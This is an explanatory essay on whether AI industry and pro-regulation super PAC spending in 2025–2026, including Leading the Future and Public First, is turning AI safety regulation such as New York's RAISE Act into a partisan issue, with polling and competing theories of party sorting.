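# Whether industry opposition makes AI safety a partisan issue

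## The fight over AI rules and what it means for an issue to turn partisan

AI safety regulation refers to rules intended to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as requirements for testing, incident reports, published safety plans and ways to keep AI systems under human control. Congress has not passed a general law of this kind, and a few American states have acted first. Since August 2025, AI investors and executives have put large sums into political committees that oppose candidates who want stronger rules. Rival committees, whose backers include an AI company, have spent money to defend those candidates. Each camp supports both Democrats and Republicans, but the fight could still split AI safety along party lines, as happened with climate change.

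### What the rules ask of companies

New York has one of the most detailed AI laws, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which leaves out nearly every business that only uses AI or builds small products on it.

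The act also covers only a narrow set of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The act does not cover lost jobs or data centers' electricity use, though both are prominent in public argument about AI.

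A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule, it sends a new state office a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens get no right to sue.

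The act is mostly a disclosure law, with penalties for companies that break their own published promises. It sets no safety standard that a model must meet, and it doesn't let the state stop a release because the model looks dangerous. After pressure from the technology industry, the final text requires less of developers than the version the legislature passed in June 2025, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

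### Why some companies and investors want a federal law instead

Preemption is a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. One argument for it is that developers sell the same model in every state and would rather follow one set of rules. For example, New York took over much of California's wording and the same size thresholds but gives developers three days to report an incident instead of California's 15, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, and that a patchwork of costly local policies would hobble the United States in its race with China.

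Others think the patchwork is largely imaginary. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. This seems closer to the truth for frontier safety laws, since New York copied so much of California's. Thierer's count also includes AI bills of every sort, most of which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Congress could replace state AI laws with stricter federal rules or with almost nothing. The House voted for roughly the second option in 2025, when it passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had both supported the idea. Senators of both parties blocked it. President Trump has since demanded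 a single federal standard in an executive order, which Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes as seeking a "minimally burdensome" one. People who favor safety rules therefore tend to assume that a "national framework" means weak rules, whatever its supporters intend.

### Super PACs and the method borrowed from crypto

Federal law limits one person's donations to a candidate's campaign to $7,000 across a primary and a general election, but a political committee called a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with them. Super PACs emerged after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Corporations and very rich individuals have since become a major source of election money, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs must disclose their donors,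 but many work alongside "social welfare" nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s, which do not have to.

The cryptocurrency industry used a super PAC, Fairshake, to advance a single business interest, and built up a very large fund for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake punished candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and spent heavily to support allies, or possible allies, in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who then lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Although no one can show that either would have won otherwise, other politicians concluded that opposing the industry could hurt them.

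The ads did not mention crypto. Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the sponsors want to change what politicians expect to happen to them, which doesn't require persuading voters about crypto or AI. They therefore buy ads on whatever voters in a district care about most, such as inflation or health care. A legislator who has seen $10 million of advertising defeat a colleague has a reason to vote the industry's way even if most constituents would say they disagree.

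This works best when salience is low. Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote, which is different from their opinion on it. Eighty percent of a district may favor strict AI rules, but if none of them would change their vote over it, their representative can side with a donor without losing their votes. Eth, who wants more regulation, expected that a visible fight between two rich sides would raise the salience of AI and thereby weaken the method.

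AI money has closely followed the crypto pattern. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Two groups funded by the same anti-regulation network backed candidates from opposite parties, with one praising the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and the other promoting the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." The rival network also funded one ad for a Republican and one for a Democrat, both in Texas. None of these four ads mentioned AI. One exception was the first ad against the congressional candidate Alex Bores, which attacked him over the RAISE Act, a bill he had sponsored as a New York legislator. But most of these ads don't show where either party stands on AI, so if the spending does make AI safety partisan, it probably does so through news coverage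 and politicians' reactions.

### Who is spending, and for what

| Network | What it wants | Main sources of money | Arm for Democrats | Arm for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal law with light rules | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Think Big | American Mission |
| Meta's committees | State politicians friendly to AI | Meta | Making Our Tomorrow | Forge the Future Project |
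| Public First | Safeguards on advanced AI | Anthropic (for its nonprofit); individual donors | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules; less AI money in politics | Tech workers, unions, parents | None | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Democrats as the party that stands up to the AI industry | Democratic donors | Works only for Democrats | None |

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the first and largest of the networks opposed to strict rules. Koltai reports that it received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation under pressure from tech workers, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). One of the network's two leaders, Zac Moffatt,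 runs a Republican consulting firm. The other, Josh Vlasto, once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and is also a spokesman for Fairshake. By late October 2026, the network had sent $20 million to each of its Democratic and Republican arms.

Leading the Future says it aims to elect people from both parties who support a federal AI policy in place of a state-by-state approach, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported. Its launch announcement, carried by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China take the lead. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, talks to the public about AI directly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising,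 partly to answer what Moffatt and Vlasto called "misinformation."

Meta has concentrated on state politics. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* lists four super PACs, including one for each party. Quartz reported that a Republican strategist runs an older one, the American Technology Excellence Project, and that a Democratic firm helps manage it.

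A smaller group on the industry's side breaks the two-party pattern. Innovation Council Action, backed by White House AI adviser David Sacks, plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Such a scorecard measures loyalty to a party leader as much as views on AI.

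Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First in late 2025 as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to super PACs for each party. The group opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) named Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had fought such an effort in Congress, as one of the candidates the group favors. Stewart frames the cause as protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology away from China, and he said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* that these "are not partisan issues."

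The best-known donor to Public First Action is Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and competes directly with OpenAI. Reuters described Anthropic's first gift as money for candidates, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two gifts, which total $40 million, may be used to influence any election. Even so, a restricted gift frees other donors' money for campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further $1 million of his own without that restriction. Anthropic's published demands go well beyond the RAISE Act. It wants independent evaluation of the riskiest models and a way for governments to slow or block their release.

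The AI industry is therefore on both sides of this fight, and "industry opposition" refers to only part of the industry, chiefly certain investors, OpenAI's president and Meta. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions* that these opponents explain the split by arguing that regulation entrenches the leading companies, including Anthropic. That would give Anthropic a commercial motive for wanting rules, but it would not show that the rules are bad.

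Two newer groups want regulation but distrust AI companies in general. The Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with about $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents (The Next Web, *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest*, 2026). In the general election, it first targeted two Republicans and a Democrat, all backed by Leading the Future. Rob Flaherty, of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together, which spends only against Republicans. It began with $4 million against four House members (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026) and then moved on to two senators (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). Of the groups that want stronger rules, only Tomorrow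 Together is openly trying to make AI a Democratic issue.

### Sorting, polarization and the party gap

Tomorrow Together is seeking what political scientists call issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A party can own an issue even when voters in both parties agree on it. Nearly all Republicans and nearly all Democrats could want AI companies to test their models, and most of them could still trust Democrats more to write the law.

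People often confuse polarization with partisan sorting. Polarization is movement of opinion toward opposed extremes. Partisan sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to match their party, whether or not views overall grow more extreme. The usual measure of sorting is the party gap, the percentage of Democrats who give a particular answer to one question in one poll minus the percentage of Republicans who give it.

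An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate how much AI regulation they want on a scale from 1 (far less) to 5 (far more), where 4 and 5 both count as wanting more. At the start, half of each party chooses 2 (somewhat less) and half chooses 4 (somewhat more).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone together | Party gap on "more regulation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
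| Start | 50 at 2, 50 at 4 | 50 at 2, 50 at 4 | 100 at 2, 100 at 4 | 0 points |
| Polarization without sorting | 50 at 1, 50 at 5 | 50 at 1, 50 at 5 | 100 at 1, 100 at 5 | 0 points |
| Sorting without polarization | 10 at 2, 90 at 4 | 90 at 2, 10 at 4 | 100 at 2, 100 at 4 | 80 points |

In the second row, everyone has moved to an extreme and the country is angrier about AI, but party still doesn't predict a person's opinion. In the third row, nobody holds an extreme view and opinion in the country overall is the same as at the start, but party now predicts a person's opinion nine times out of ten. That could happen because 40 people in each party changed their minds to fit in or because 40 in each kept their opinions and switched parties, and a single poll can't distinguish the two.

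The third row is more worrying for a law that has to outlast changes of government. In the second row, each party contains people who strongly want the law, so neither can easily campaign on repealing it. In the third, a change of majority brings in a party whose voters mostly want less regulation.

### Four things that can turn partisan

Voters can divide by party over which AI policies they want even when they share the same worries. A Republican and a Democrat may be equally afraid of an AI system that escapes human control, while the Republican doubts that a new state office would reduce the risk and expects it only to collect paperwork. If many voters in each party thought this way, polls would show a wide party gap on regulation but none on fear.

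Politicians' votes can divide much faster than public opinion. Lawmakers listen to party leaders, donors and primary voters, and when a president signals which side the party is on (a party cue), a legislature can split along party lines within weeks, long before most voters have noticed the issue. Voters can also begin to divide first, while lawmakers of both parties are still voting together for a bill.

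The fourth is companies' reputations. Republicans could come to see Anthropic as a Democratic company, or Democrats could come to see OpenAI as a Republican one, even if both groups still wanted the same tests for dangerous models. This would probably matter most to Public First, whose best-known backer is Anthropic. If Republican voters turned against Anthropic, Republican candidates might refuse the network's help, even if they agreed with it about the rules.

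## Four views of what industry opposition does

The largest networks on both sides say they want allies in both parties, but that doesn't show what effect their spending has. Some people expect the industry's money to divide Republicans and Democrats, while others expect it to turn voters of both parties against the companies. A third view is that presidents and party leaders decide whether an issue becomes partisan, and donors hardly matter. One writer sympathetic to AI safety thinks its own campaigners could provoke the opposition they fear.

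### Industry money sorts the parties

A company that wants few rules will find the party that already distrusts regulation most receptive, so it takes its money and arguments there first. That party's politicians repeat the arguments, and their voters, who trust them, gradually come to agree. The other party sees an advantage in taking the opposite side and does so, which leaves opinion on AI safety divided along party lines.

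Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, made the accusation behind this view in November 2025, when he said, "The AI industry controls this White House" (Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Republican leaders' positions do closely match the industry's. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the network would mostly agree with David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC, in an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, that state AI laws are "hurting innovation," which is close to the network's wording. Vice President JD Vance has also repeated the argument that regulation entrenches the largest companies. When the heads of leading AI companies asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said the request felt like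 a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*).

None of this proves that politicians adopted investors' arguments because of money. Republicans objected to business regulation long before large AI models existed, and they could have reached the same conclusions on their own.

There are also signs of the last step, in which the other party takes the opposite side. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, argued after the midterms that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. But the same series carried an essay by a Republican, Representative Nathaniel Moran, who promised in his title that Republicans could help America win the AI race "safely," so the two parties were not yet offering voters opposite things. Democratic leaders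 also seemed reluctant to take up the fight against large technology companies in September 2026, even though the party's strategists considered the backlash against those companies tailor-made for Democrats, according to Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*.

The chain is most likely to fail at the step where Republican voters have to change their minds. Polls find that many of them want stronger AI rules, and the industry's ads give them little reason to reconsider, since most don't mention AI. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, thinks the White House is losing these voters. He told Weigel that Trump's AI policy is unpopular because his main adviser on it represents Big Tech, whose interests are "fundamentally misaligned with the base."

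Leading the Future describes itself very differently. Its launch announcement, carried by Georgia CEO, called it the AI industry's first "comprehensive, bipartisan effort" to elect sympathetic candidates. It chose to start in three states governed by Democrats (New York, California and Illinois) and one governed by Republicans (Ohio). Vlasto had been chief of staff to New York's Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo, while Moffatt's firm had worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. In May 2026, the network endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation. Vlasto told Axios that the network wanted a coalition of policymakers who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside."

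On this account, the country divides into a sensible middle and a fringe that wants to stop AI. Vlasto and Moffatt spoke of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down, and Vlasto told Weigel that Alex Bores was a tool of effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. The network has also accepted some regulation. CNBC reported that the network came to support one AI law after changes to the text, though it kept opposing a lawmaker who had backed the earlier version.

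The network's claim to be bipartisan seems sincere, at least about where its money goes. But equal spending may not affect both parties equally. A Republican who sides with the network is agreeing with the president, while a Democrat who does so is often breaking with colleagues. If the network won over enough Democrats, both parties would have a wing that wanted light rules, and the issue wouldn't divide along party lines. It would become partisan if the network won over Republicans but not Democrats, which is not what its donors are paying for.

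### Attacks unite voters against the industry

Weigel, a politics reporter at Semafor, thought by November 2025 that Leading the Future's first attack had failed. The network targeted Bores when he was far from the lead in a crowded Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, and the attack gave him publicity and an enemy he was glad to have. "They sound terrified that I will stand up to them," Bores told Weigel.

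Weigel argued that AI differs from crypto, the product Fairshake defended. Only a small minority of Americans own crypto, so few voters had reason to resent it. AI affects people through the chatbots their children use, their jobs and their electricity bills, and anger about it was growing faster than many in either party had expected. A network that copies Fairshake's method may therefore be paying to draw attention to an unpopular industry.

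If an attack from the AI industry helps a candidate, other candidates will notice, and politicians in both parties will compete to look tough on the companies. Voters will then oppose the industry instead of one another. Weigel found potential for this on the right as well as the left. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was about to retire, insisted that states keep the right to regulate AI. Some of Trump's supporters shared some Democrats' worries about lost jobs, lonely men who talk to chatbots and the decline of reading.

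Public First's founders have built their network on this view. Chris Stewart, the Republican, denies that the issue is partisan. At the launch, he described it as a question of whether a very powerful technology would get meaningful oversight, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Brad Carson, the Democrat, said the issue "transcends party labels," as Raw Story reported in *'Transcends party labels'*. By June 2026, Carson went further, telling supporters that championing AI safety was no longer a political risk and that the risk now lay in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards," as Axios reported. The group had raised $20 million in ten days and credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Both men raise money for the cause, so their optimism is to be expected, but candidates' behavior can show whether Carson is right.

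Politicians in both parties were afraid to oppose the AI industry in September 2026, even though large majorities of their own voters wanted them to, according to *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026). Their fear is some evidence against the view that an industry attack reliably helps its target, since they would then have less to fear. But politicians may have been slow to notice that attacks help, and the midterms gave them new results to consider.

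Weigel's own reporting also gives a reason to doubt that both parties will keep opposing the industry. He observed that attacking it "worked every Democratic muscle." Protecting children from chatbots felt to Democrats like fighting the tobacco companies in the 1990s, and they were already used to accusing Republicans of serving billionaires. A Republican who attacks the industry also has to criticize the president's policy. After the 2026 midterms, the technology journalist Brian Merchant described people as "angry, and united" in *A generative election* (2026). But he also cited a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats had run ads against technology companies or data centers. Campaigning like this could make opposition to the industry a Democratic issue.

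Turning anger into agreement on safety law is harder still. Merchant's main evidence was a series of local votes against data centers, and someone who opposes a nearby data center may have no opinion on incident reports for frontier models. The industry can also change its message. Days after Vlasto spoke to Weigel, Leading the Future's nonprofit began running ads calling for national AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. When both sides promise standards, voters have more trouble telling which side is resisting them.

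Anthropic's funding of Public First also makes it harder to portray the public as united against the companies. *Public First*, Citation Needed's profile of the network, notes that critics doubt Anthropic's motives, and Republicans who already suspect a hidden agenda can doubt them too.

### Party leaders choose the sides

Republican leaders had taken their position before Leading the Future existed, so its super PACs may have had little influence on it. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump's approach since his first day back in office as building faster, regulating less and beating China. In February 2025, six months before the network launched, Vance warned European leaders in a Paris speech against burdening AI with regulation.

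On this view, few voters have settled opinions on how to regulate frontier models, so they look for someone to tell them which side is theirs. A president does this by linking AI to political disputes they already know. Lawmakers take the same position because they depend on the president's supporters. Donors then fund candidates on either side of a division that the donors didn't create.

One such quarrel is over regulation itself. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), wrote that Republicans were following the Trump administration in casting doubt on any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and the danger of concentrated corporate power. Sanders and Schneier thought these positions broadly matched the parties' past views on technology, despite the Democrats' corporate wing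 and Trump's unpredictable populism.

Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the White House has defended its plan to override state laws by complaining of "woke" laws in Democratic states, and that its examples include both Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Colorado's law was written to prevent discrimination by automated systems, including by race. Calling both laws "woke" makes the RAISE Act, which addresses catastrophic risk, look like part of an older argument about race. Vance did something similar in Paris when he listed keeping AI free of ideological censorship among the administration's four priorities.

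Data centers connect AI to environmental politics. Trump applies the same policy to them as to AI models, so a voter who objects to a new data center over its power or water use may come to oppose the president's whole approach to AI.

Research on legislatures offers some support for this view. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan, including disagreement about what the problem is, disagreement about which kind of policy to use, and which outside groups take part. Those groups include companies, so the study doesn't attribute polarization to party leaders alone, but it does suggest that lawmakers can divide over AI without anyone buying ads.

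Parties elsewhere have also fitted AI to their existing concerns. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of what politicians in 33 parliaments say about AI and work, found that parties were free to connect AI to older conflicts because its economic effects remained unclear. The mainstream right spoke of national modernization, while the radical left spoke of vulnerable workers. But social democrats mostly sided with the right in wanting governments to encourage AI, and only the radical left clearly preferred restriction. The study concerns jobs, so it offers little evidence about the politics of catastrophic risk. Still, it gives little reason to think the main parties of left and right must end up on opposite sides.

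In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower pace. If Republican leaders took their positions from AI companies in general, they should have softened them then. Trump instead blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. Sacks said the companies were free to slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed, though he also proposed a summit with Trump and the heads of the labs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the venture capitalists close to Trump still opposed regulation and saw the warnings as a ploy. Republican leaders may have been listening to investors while ignoring the labs.

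A president's signal is hard to separate from his donors' wishes when his adviser on the subject comes from their industry. Murphy and Toscano agree on little else, but both think the industry shaped Trump's position. If they are right, a Republican voter who follows Trump on AI is indirectly following the companies.

Leaders also have to agree with each other before their supporters can follow them. John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk." Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development." Democrats didn't agree either. Basu found them increasingly alarmed but undecided about what to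 do. Their proposals ranged from a special Senate committee to a ban on superintelligence backed by prison terms of up to 20 years. Barack Obama was urging the party to make AI a top priority, but in private, so voters couldn't take a cue from him.

### Safety campaigners provoke the opposition

In September 2025, just after Leading the Future launched, Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued that a mass movement for AI safety was likely to do more harm than good. Leicht writes about the politics of AI and wants governments to take its dangers seriously. Some safety advocates had grown tired of quiet work with experts and officials and wanted such a movement to pressure politicians.

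His first reason is that the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to bring large numbers of people out to protest. A movement would need to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, which motivate far more people. Its demands would also have to stay simple and fixed, whereas good safety policy changes with the technology. Leicht notes that a movement built a few years earlier around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union could unite very different people around a single demand, but AI safety has no such demand.

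Leicht expects an AI safety movement to lose direction, and other causes with more popular demands to take it over, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths to justify each change as they moved from seat belts to car design to speed limits.

His second reason is that wealthy donors' involvement could discredit support that already exists. The conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition on the right to the proposed ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators then voted to strip out. Leicht thinks this worked because senators believed the anger was real. In his view, politicians don't care much about the few thousand votes an organized group can deliver. They treat the group as a sign of a wider mood, but stop doing so if they learn that wealthy donors built it. Leicht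 reports that senior Trump administration officials already watched where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could trace to its main funders.

Leicht also worries about guilt by association. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart. AI safety groups often share funders, which makes them harder to distinguish. Later events have given this worry some support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how, in April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but anyone who wanted to discredit AI safety as a whole could now cite it.

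So far the argument is about a movement that fails, with little about Republicans and Democrats. *The Flood*, Leicht's later essay about money, deals more directly with the parties. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have created a federal version of the strongest state laws on frontier AI, with better enforcement, and increased funding for the federal AI testing center. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

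A safety campaigner could reasonably accept or refuse that trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, refused it and ran ads against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads left out the draft's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One closed with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who says he liked the draft, doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries more about the effect on other politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with the main groups on some other question, because they have now seen that saying so may bring attack ads.

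Leicht thinks the campaigners' choice of allies makes this worse. Public First's side joined with labor unions, child-safety groups and populists of both parties to defeat the ban on state laws. Most of those allies would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules about catastrophic risk, so the coalition can stop bills but is bad at making deals. He also describes the coalition as left of center. If nearly all safety money goes through a few such groups, opponents can raise funds and run ads against them, and a Republican who might have supported testing for dangerous models won't want to be associated with them.

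Leicht sees early signs of this in the New York primary, where both networks spent heavily and neither could explain the result convincingly. He writes that such spending tends to turn any race it enters into one about AI. He reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI and that some candidates refuse to discuss it.

It is unclear whether avoidance will turn into party hostility. Politicians who say nothing have not joined the other side, and they may speak up when the subject becomes safer. Trahan, whom the ads attacked, was still arguing for AI rules in December 2026, though the ads may have deterred colleagues who were less invested in the subject. It is also unclear whose money frightened the politicians who stayed silent. Wilkins reported fear of the industry, while Leicht blames the escalation between the two sides. A candidate who avoids AI because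 both networks might attack is evidence for both accounts.

The reply to Leicht starts from Eth's expectation that, if the safety side didn't spend, the AI industry would gain roughly the dominance that crypto enjoyed, because nobody would pay to defend the legislators it attacked. If both sides had large donors, Eth reasoned, politicians would find it easier to take the side most voters favored. He also thought Public First could afford to spend less than its rival, because the first ads in a primary, which tell people who a candidate is, do more than later ones. Another reason he gave was that politicians had always known the industry might spend against them, but organized money on the other side surprised them. Carson likewise promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

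Both Eth and Leicht expect the fight to make AI more prominent, but Eth thinks this gives voters more power, while Leicht thinks it makes politicians avoid the issue. Leicht accepts that some money is needed to help politicians in every camp find a way of talking about AI safety that suits them, but he thinks millions more in a contested race would then achieve little. In *The Flood*, he wants many separate groups, some of them acceptable to conservatives, so that no party has a single target. His emphasis has shifted considerably since his earlier warning about movements, although even then he recommended small groups that spoke for particular constituencies, such as young people or artists.

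Others argue that staying out of politics is not a viable option for AI safety. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that organized groups will shape the result. If the AI safety community avoids politics, "its concerns will be left out," he told Transformer. Leicht could answer that a coalition might use safety advocates' money and then leave out their concerns anyway, since extinction ranks near the bottom of the public's worries about AI in polls.

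*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post by garrison (2026), directly challenges the fear of partisan champions. It argues that a politician who adopts a popular policy gains support without reducing support for the policy. For example, when Bernie Sanders criticized Flock, a company that sells surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him. The post also cites Trump's retreat on tariffs under fierce Democratic criticism, which it attributes to the tariffs' unpopularity. These cases show that a partisan attack can work on an unpopular policy. They are weaker evidence of how voters' views change over several years, and climate change suggests that broad early concern may not protect an issue from becoming partisan. The post also recommends funding groups on the right that worry about AI, which Leicht would welcome.

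### What each view predicts

| | Party gaps after August 2025 | Lawmakers | Whose signals voters follow | Whether a law needs both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry money sorts the parties | Grow, as Republican voters hear the industry's case | Split by party, except for Democrats the industry wins over | Politicians who repeat the industry's case | Yes, or the next majority may repeal it |
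| Attacks unite voters against the industry | Stay small, as voters in both parties turn on the companies | Vote together once they stop fearing the money | Nobody's in particular; industry support becomes a liability | Yes, but both would be willing |
| Party leaders choose the sides | Grow after leaders speak, whatever donors spend | Follow the president, and move if he moves | Presidents and party leaders | It needs the president first |
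| Safety campaigners provoke the opposition | Grow after their campaigns become visible, starting with opinions of the groups themselves | Avoid the subject, then harden against it | Opponents who tie safety to unpopular activists | Yes, and attack ads make that harder |

A party gap that widened between mid-2025 and late 2026 wouldn't settle much on its own. The industry's spending, Trump's campaign against state laws and the safety side's advertising all increased over those months, so a wider gap would fit three of the four views. A flat gap would be more informative, because only the view that the public will be united predicts it. Even then, the interpretation would depend on whether the poll question was about fear of AI, regulation or particular companies.

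Lawmakers offer a better test because their campaign money and votes are on record. If donors determine lawmakers' positions, the Democrats whom Leading the Future supports should vote differently from other Democrats in similar districts. If the president determines Republicans' positions, they should shift together when he changes his mind, including those who never received industry money. If Leicht is right, there should be fewer sponsors and more evasive answers, which are harder to count.

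Voters' views are most informative when the politicians they usually trust disagree. In September 2026, a Republican in Michigan could hear Trump dismiss the danger and Rogers, Trump's ally, call for a slowdown. Whichever of them that voter believed, the choice would be better evidence of party leaders' power than the views of any number of voters who agree with both.

Writers already disagree about how much an AI law needs support from both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Leicht writes that an AI law will therefore have to make sense to people in every political camp. On the morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) calculated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 seats and need only four Republicans. He also thought that Trump, who would still have to sign the bill, might now do so. Two months earlier, Basu could hardly imagine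 agreement on federal regulation before early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Hashim may be right about passage, but four Republican votes would do little to protect the law from a later Republican majority whose voters had come to see it as Democratic.

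## How far voters have divided by party

In the autumn of 2026, Republican and Democratic voters still wanted much the same AI safety rules. They disagreed more, sometimes by over 20 points, about whether AI was moving too fast, whether the government had done enough and whether to trust the people in charge. Some of these differences predate the AI super PACs, so the super PACs can't have caused all of them.

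### Worry about AI

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but the gap had almost closed by June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the figures were 50% and 51% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults.

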